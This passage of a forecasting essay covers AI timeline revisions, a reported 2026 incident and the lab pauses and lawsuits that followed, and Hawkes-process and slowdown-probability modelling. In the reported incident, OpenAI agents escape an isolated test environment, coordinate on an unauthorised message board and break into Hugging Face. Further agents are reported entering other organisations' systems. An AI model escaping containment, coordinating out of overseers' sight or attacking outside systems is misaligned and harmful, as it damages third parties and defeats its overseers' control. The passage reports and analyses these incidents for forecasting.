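The first model's corrections alone, from 55% to 30%, added 0.06 to the sum of squared changes. Nobody can extend the sum to November 2026 from the headline forecasts, because the team switched from forecasting the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder and then to the SAR, and also added a condition. The test is possible only if a forecasting group publishes the probability of the same event by the same date in every update.

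The revisions also cannot establish whether the latest dates are right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of the SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. If it arrives in 2027, the first model, despite its bug, will have been closer than the corrected one.

Mowshowitz's other complaint, which is more serious for calibration, is that people should have made many of these updates months earlier, since the labs had been describing the acceleration in public. If a careful reader of Anthropic's September estimate could have predicted that the AI Futures dates would soon move earlier, then the August forecast was already out of date, and waiting for METR's report made the November revision larger than necessary.

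## The Hugging Face break-in and calls for a slowdown

The latest AI Futures dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 made that assumption less certain, and by early September two leading labs had each paused part of their training.

OpenAI had been running AI agents on cybersecurity tasks in a supposedly isolated environment. The agents got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July.

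The break-in was a news shock because it changed what people knew about the labs' control over their agents without changing what the agents could do. It was a smaller shock for readers of METR's Frontier Risk Report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, that report had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

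### What the break-in set off

Pressure for a slowdown was building before OpenAI's disclosure in July. In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group that could oversee pre-release testing of powerful models (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). In June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. On 14 July, a week before the disclosure, *AI & Tech Brief* (Guggenheim, 2026) described the push for a moratorium on data centres as going mainstream among House Democrats.

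The break-in clearly led to some later events. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks, and its largest planned run stayed on hold after that, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. Anthropic searched its records, found that its models had also entered other organisations' systems, and paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

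California's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the attack and sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified.

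The employees' letter of 28 July is harder to classify. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The letter came a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but it asked for the ability to slow down, which Anthropic had already wanted in June. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry credited the letter with the training pauses. The break-in better explains OpenAI's pause. Sam Altman had said by 30 July that the incident forced OpenAI to stop training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

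In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. On 30 November he proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He also revealed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports him saying that no security incident caused the delay. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano went further in November and called for a pause, but Mowshowitz lists that call among the reactions to METR's report on faster research at Anthropic.

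### A small interruption

At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a complete two-week halt reduces growth by about half a point and a six-week halt by about 1.6 points. Record-setting models scatter around the trend by about 1.2 points, so nobody could reliably detect such pauses in the index. METR reported a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic only a few months after the company had paused some training.

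Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay can therefore change which company leads while hardly affecting a forecast of how capable the world's best model will be.

His other measure could matter more for the trend because it delays every model that advances the frontier. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each such model before using it in research on improving later models. If a new model arrives every 13 weeks and each can be used to build the next only after a two-week wait, the cycle becomes 15 weeks and progress slows by at most 13%. If faster research shortened the cycle to four weeks, the same wait would slow progress by up to a third. The true effect would be smaller in both cases, because Anthropic would keep using older models in its research during the wait.

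Forecasters can include a fixed rule like this in the trend. The 2026 training pauses were ad hoc, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, criticised them for that. He told Nolan that pacing should be predictable and verifiable.

### What forecasters had expected

The forecast closest to the event is Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025). In mid-2025, its 14 forecasters had a median of July 2028 and an interquartile range of January 2027 to May 2030. If the Hugging Face break-in counts under the question's rules, it came six months before the lower quartile. Another reading from 2025 gives a median of June 2029, so this small group's forecast was not very stable.

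Forecasters had little doubt that such an incident would happen eventually. Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* stood at 88% for a report before 2033, and the equivalent question on Metaculus at 95%. If the hazard rate was constant from mid-2025, these forecasts and the 2028 median give the following chances of an incident by 21 July 2026:

| Forecast in 2025 | Implied chance by 21 July 2026 |
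|---|---|
| Median of July 2028 | 21% |
| 88% before 2033 | 26% |
| 95% before 2033 | 34% |

The attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The forecasts are compatible with that, since a company can foresee an event and have a duty to guard against it even if the event has only a one in four chance of happening within a year.

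Forecasts over short periods implied a higher hazard rate. In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) gave a 5% chance of such a report before the end of the year, and none came. With three weeks left, 5% implies a hazard rate of about 0.8 a year, compared with about 0.2 for the forecast with the 2028 median. Some of the 5% may have reflected the chance that an earlier event would turn out to count. Forecasters can also easily enter 5% when they mean "very unlikely", and the exact figure matters a lot when the period is short.

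Other forecasters expected harm too early. In mid-2023, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023) was May 2024 for the first report of someone using an AI agent to do significant harm. The upper quartile was January 2025, and the question was still unresolved later that year. In 2025, Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* gave a 34% chance of an incident by the end of 2026 that causes $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. Nobody has reported losses on that scale from the Hugging Face break-in.

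AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects median predictions from Metaculus and Manifold, including some about political responses to AI. The version of 26 June 2026, from less than four weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, lists a 16% chance of an American AI safety law or order by December. It also lists a 29% chance of a global AI pause, apparently by the first half of the 2030s, which implies a hazard rate of about 5% a year.

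Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation in the United States had largely stalled by the end of November. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any such law must survive a presidential veto, and that the administration prefers light regulation. A forecaster should therefore raise their probability that a law will be proposed much more than their probability that one will take effect.

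appliedAI's three-year outlook had named a serious accident as a reason to shift weight towards a plateau, but only if regulators responded by halting frontier development. The halts in 2026 were the labs' own decisions, and short.

### Why incidents cluster

A forecaster who sees several incidents in a few months has to work out why they came together, because different causes imply different forecasts.

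Incidents at different companies can share a cause. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed incidents in tests run by the same outside company, Irregular. Once Irregular fixes its mistake, the incident rate should fall at all four companies. Models at several labs may also become capable enough to cause incidents at about the same time. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* says the newest models appear to break the trend and predicts many more incidents if models this capable become widely available. In that case the rate would stay high or keep rising.

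One incident can also make another more likely, for example if other attackers learn from it what is possible. The rate of incidents then rises for a while and falls back.

Reports can cluster even when incidents do not. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, where it found three incidents, the earliest from April, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. Other organisations then checked their own records or answered reporters' questions. Willison (2026) has kept a public list of these cases:

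| Incident | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | 18 September |
| OpenAI agents attack RubyGems, a software library | May | September |
| OpenAI agents edit Wikimedia sites | From 12 May | October |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | 16 July |
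| Agents act against real targets in UK government tests | 25–28 July | 5 August |

Someone who estimated the hazard rate from public reports on 15 July would have counted none of these incidents, although five had already begun. By October, they might have thought that incidents were becoming more frequent, even though all the incidents in the table had begun by July. Google had known about its incidents since July but disclosed them only when a newspaper asked.

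Duplicate entries also distort news-based counts. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents in the press has an entry from 21 July titled *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). By 28 July, the monitor had at least three more entries for the same break-in.

Counting incidents per test run avoids some of these problems, because doubling the number of runs should double the number of incidents even if the models stay the same. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. In the British tests, which deliberately gave agents internet access, agents took unsanctioned action in 19 of 122 attempts, or about one in six. The two counts use different definitions, but the size of the gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on the test setup.

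### Incidents that trigger others

The usual model for events that trigger further events is a *Hawkes process*, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes. It is a random process in which each event temporarily raises the hazard rate:

hazard rate now = μ + sum over past incidents of n × β × e^(−β × time since the incident)

Here μ is the background rate of independent incidents, n is the average number of further incidents that each incident directly causes, and β controls how quickly the effect fades.

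Suppose two independent incidents occur each year and each incident causes 0.5 more on average. Those 0.5 cause another 0.25, and so on, so each independent incident starts a family with an average size of

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − n) = 2.

The long-run average is therefore 2 × 2 = 4 incidents a year.

The variance follows from the formula for a jump process, with families in place of jumps. If the number of direct follow-ups has a Poisson distribution, the variance of a family's size is n/(1 − n)³ = 4. Over a long period of t years,

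mean = 2t × 2 = 4t

variance = 2t × (2² + 4) = 16t.

The variance is four times the mean, whereas the two would be equal if incidents were independent. Over ten years, the expected number of incidents is 40 in both models, but the standard deviation is about 12.6 with triggering and 6.3 without.

The chance of an incident also depends on how recent the last one was. Suppose the effect of an incident fades by about two-thirds every three months (β = 4 a year). The chance of an incident in the next three months is then 39% after a long quiet period and 56% just after an incident. A year without incidents is also more likely, with a 14% chance if no earlier incident is still raising the rate, compared with 2% for independent incidents averaging four a year.

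The results are very sensitive to n. If each incident causes 0.8 more instead of 0.5, the average rises from four a year to ten, and the variance becomes 25 times the mean. If n reaches 1, the model has no stable average. A forecaster who estimates n from the dates of public reports will overestimate it, because disclosures trigger other disclosures.

An incident may also lower the rate of later incidents, which the basic Hawkes process cannot represent. After the break-in, OpenAI introduced monitoring that automatically pauses a model if staff do not resolve an alert within 30 minutes, and Anthropic tightened access to its systems. Such measures take time, though, and the British incidents began four days after OpenAI's disclosure. A reasonable forecast might have a higher rate for a few months and then a lower one, unless the added risk from more capable models outweighs the effect of the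 new safeguards.

### Adding the chance of a slowdown

Incidents affect forecasts of AI progress mainly through how people respond. Suppose governments or labs begin a long slowdown at a background rate of 0.1 a year, and each serious incident adds a 5% chance of one. With an average of four incidents a year, the chance of a slowdown within a year is about 25% if incidents cluster and 26% if they are independent, so clustering makes little difference here.

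Now suppose AI has a 60% chance of reaching some milestone by a given date without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. The overall probability is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%.

Readers who disagree about the politics can substitute their own probability of a slowdown. With a 10% chance the answer is 55%, and with a 50% chance it is 35%.

The forecast should also define "slowdown", including how long it must last and whether it must affect one lab or several. OpenAI's two-week pause was a deliberate slowdown in the ordinary sense, so under a loose definition the condition "no slowdown" had already failed by August 2026. But a pause that short would barely change the 60%, and the 10% applies only to a long slowdown.

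Because rapid progress can itself prompt a slowdown, the two parts of the forecast are not independent. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the milestone if nobody slows AI down | 90% | 30% |
| Chance that somebody does | 40% | 10% |

The averages are the same as before, 60% and 25%. But when no slowdown occurs, progress was probably slow to begin with, and the chance of the milestone in those cases is only 54%. The overall probability is then

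0.75 × 54% + 0.25 × 10% = 43%.

The 60% is what the probability would be if nobody were allowed to slow AI down, but the formula requires the probability in futures where nobody chooses to slow it down. A forecast that assumes full-speed development, like the AI Futures forecast, gives the first probability, which is the higher of the two. Combining it with a separate estimate of the chance of a slowdown will therefore usually overstate the overall probability.

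### Forecasts that change what happens

The chance of a slowdown may depend on the forecast itself. Christiano warned that AI might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause, presumably hoping that his warning would help prevent a takeover. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because people's choices change the risk.

Suppose the chance of a slowdown is always half the published probability of the milestone. A forecaster who publishes 60% creates a 30% chance of a slowdown, and the true probability falls to 45%. If the forecaster publishes 45% instead, the chance of a slowdown falls to 22.5%, and the true probability rises to almost 49%. Repeating the calculation leads to 48%, which remains correct after publication.

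Sometimes no such figure exists. For example, the probability might be 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and a government might be certain to impose a slowdown if the published figure is above 50%, and not otherwise. Publishing any figure above 50% would then make the true probability 10%, and publishing any other figure would make it 60%. The two conditional forecasts are correct whatever the government decides, which is a strong reason to publish them separately. Doing so also gives officials the comparison they need.

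Forecasters also have reasons to hesitate about publishing the chance of a slowdown. People who study AI progress may know little about Congress. A high figure could lead labs to train more before restrictions arrive, much as companies buy chips ahead of an export control, and a low one could discourage people from campaigning.

Leaving the figure out is worse for most readers. In the simple example, the full-speed forecast is 12.5 percentage points above the overall one. Even a rough figure removes most of that error, because a 10-point error in the probability of a slowdown changes the overall forecast by only 5 points.

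Publishing the figure also makes forecasters easier to hold to account. Someone who wants a slowdown has a motive to exaggerate how fast AI will advance without one, and if the slowdown comes, nobody can check that forecast. But anyone can still score the probability that person gave to the slowdown. Forecasts of progress over the next few months also help, because they can often be checked before any slowdown begins.
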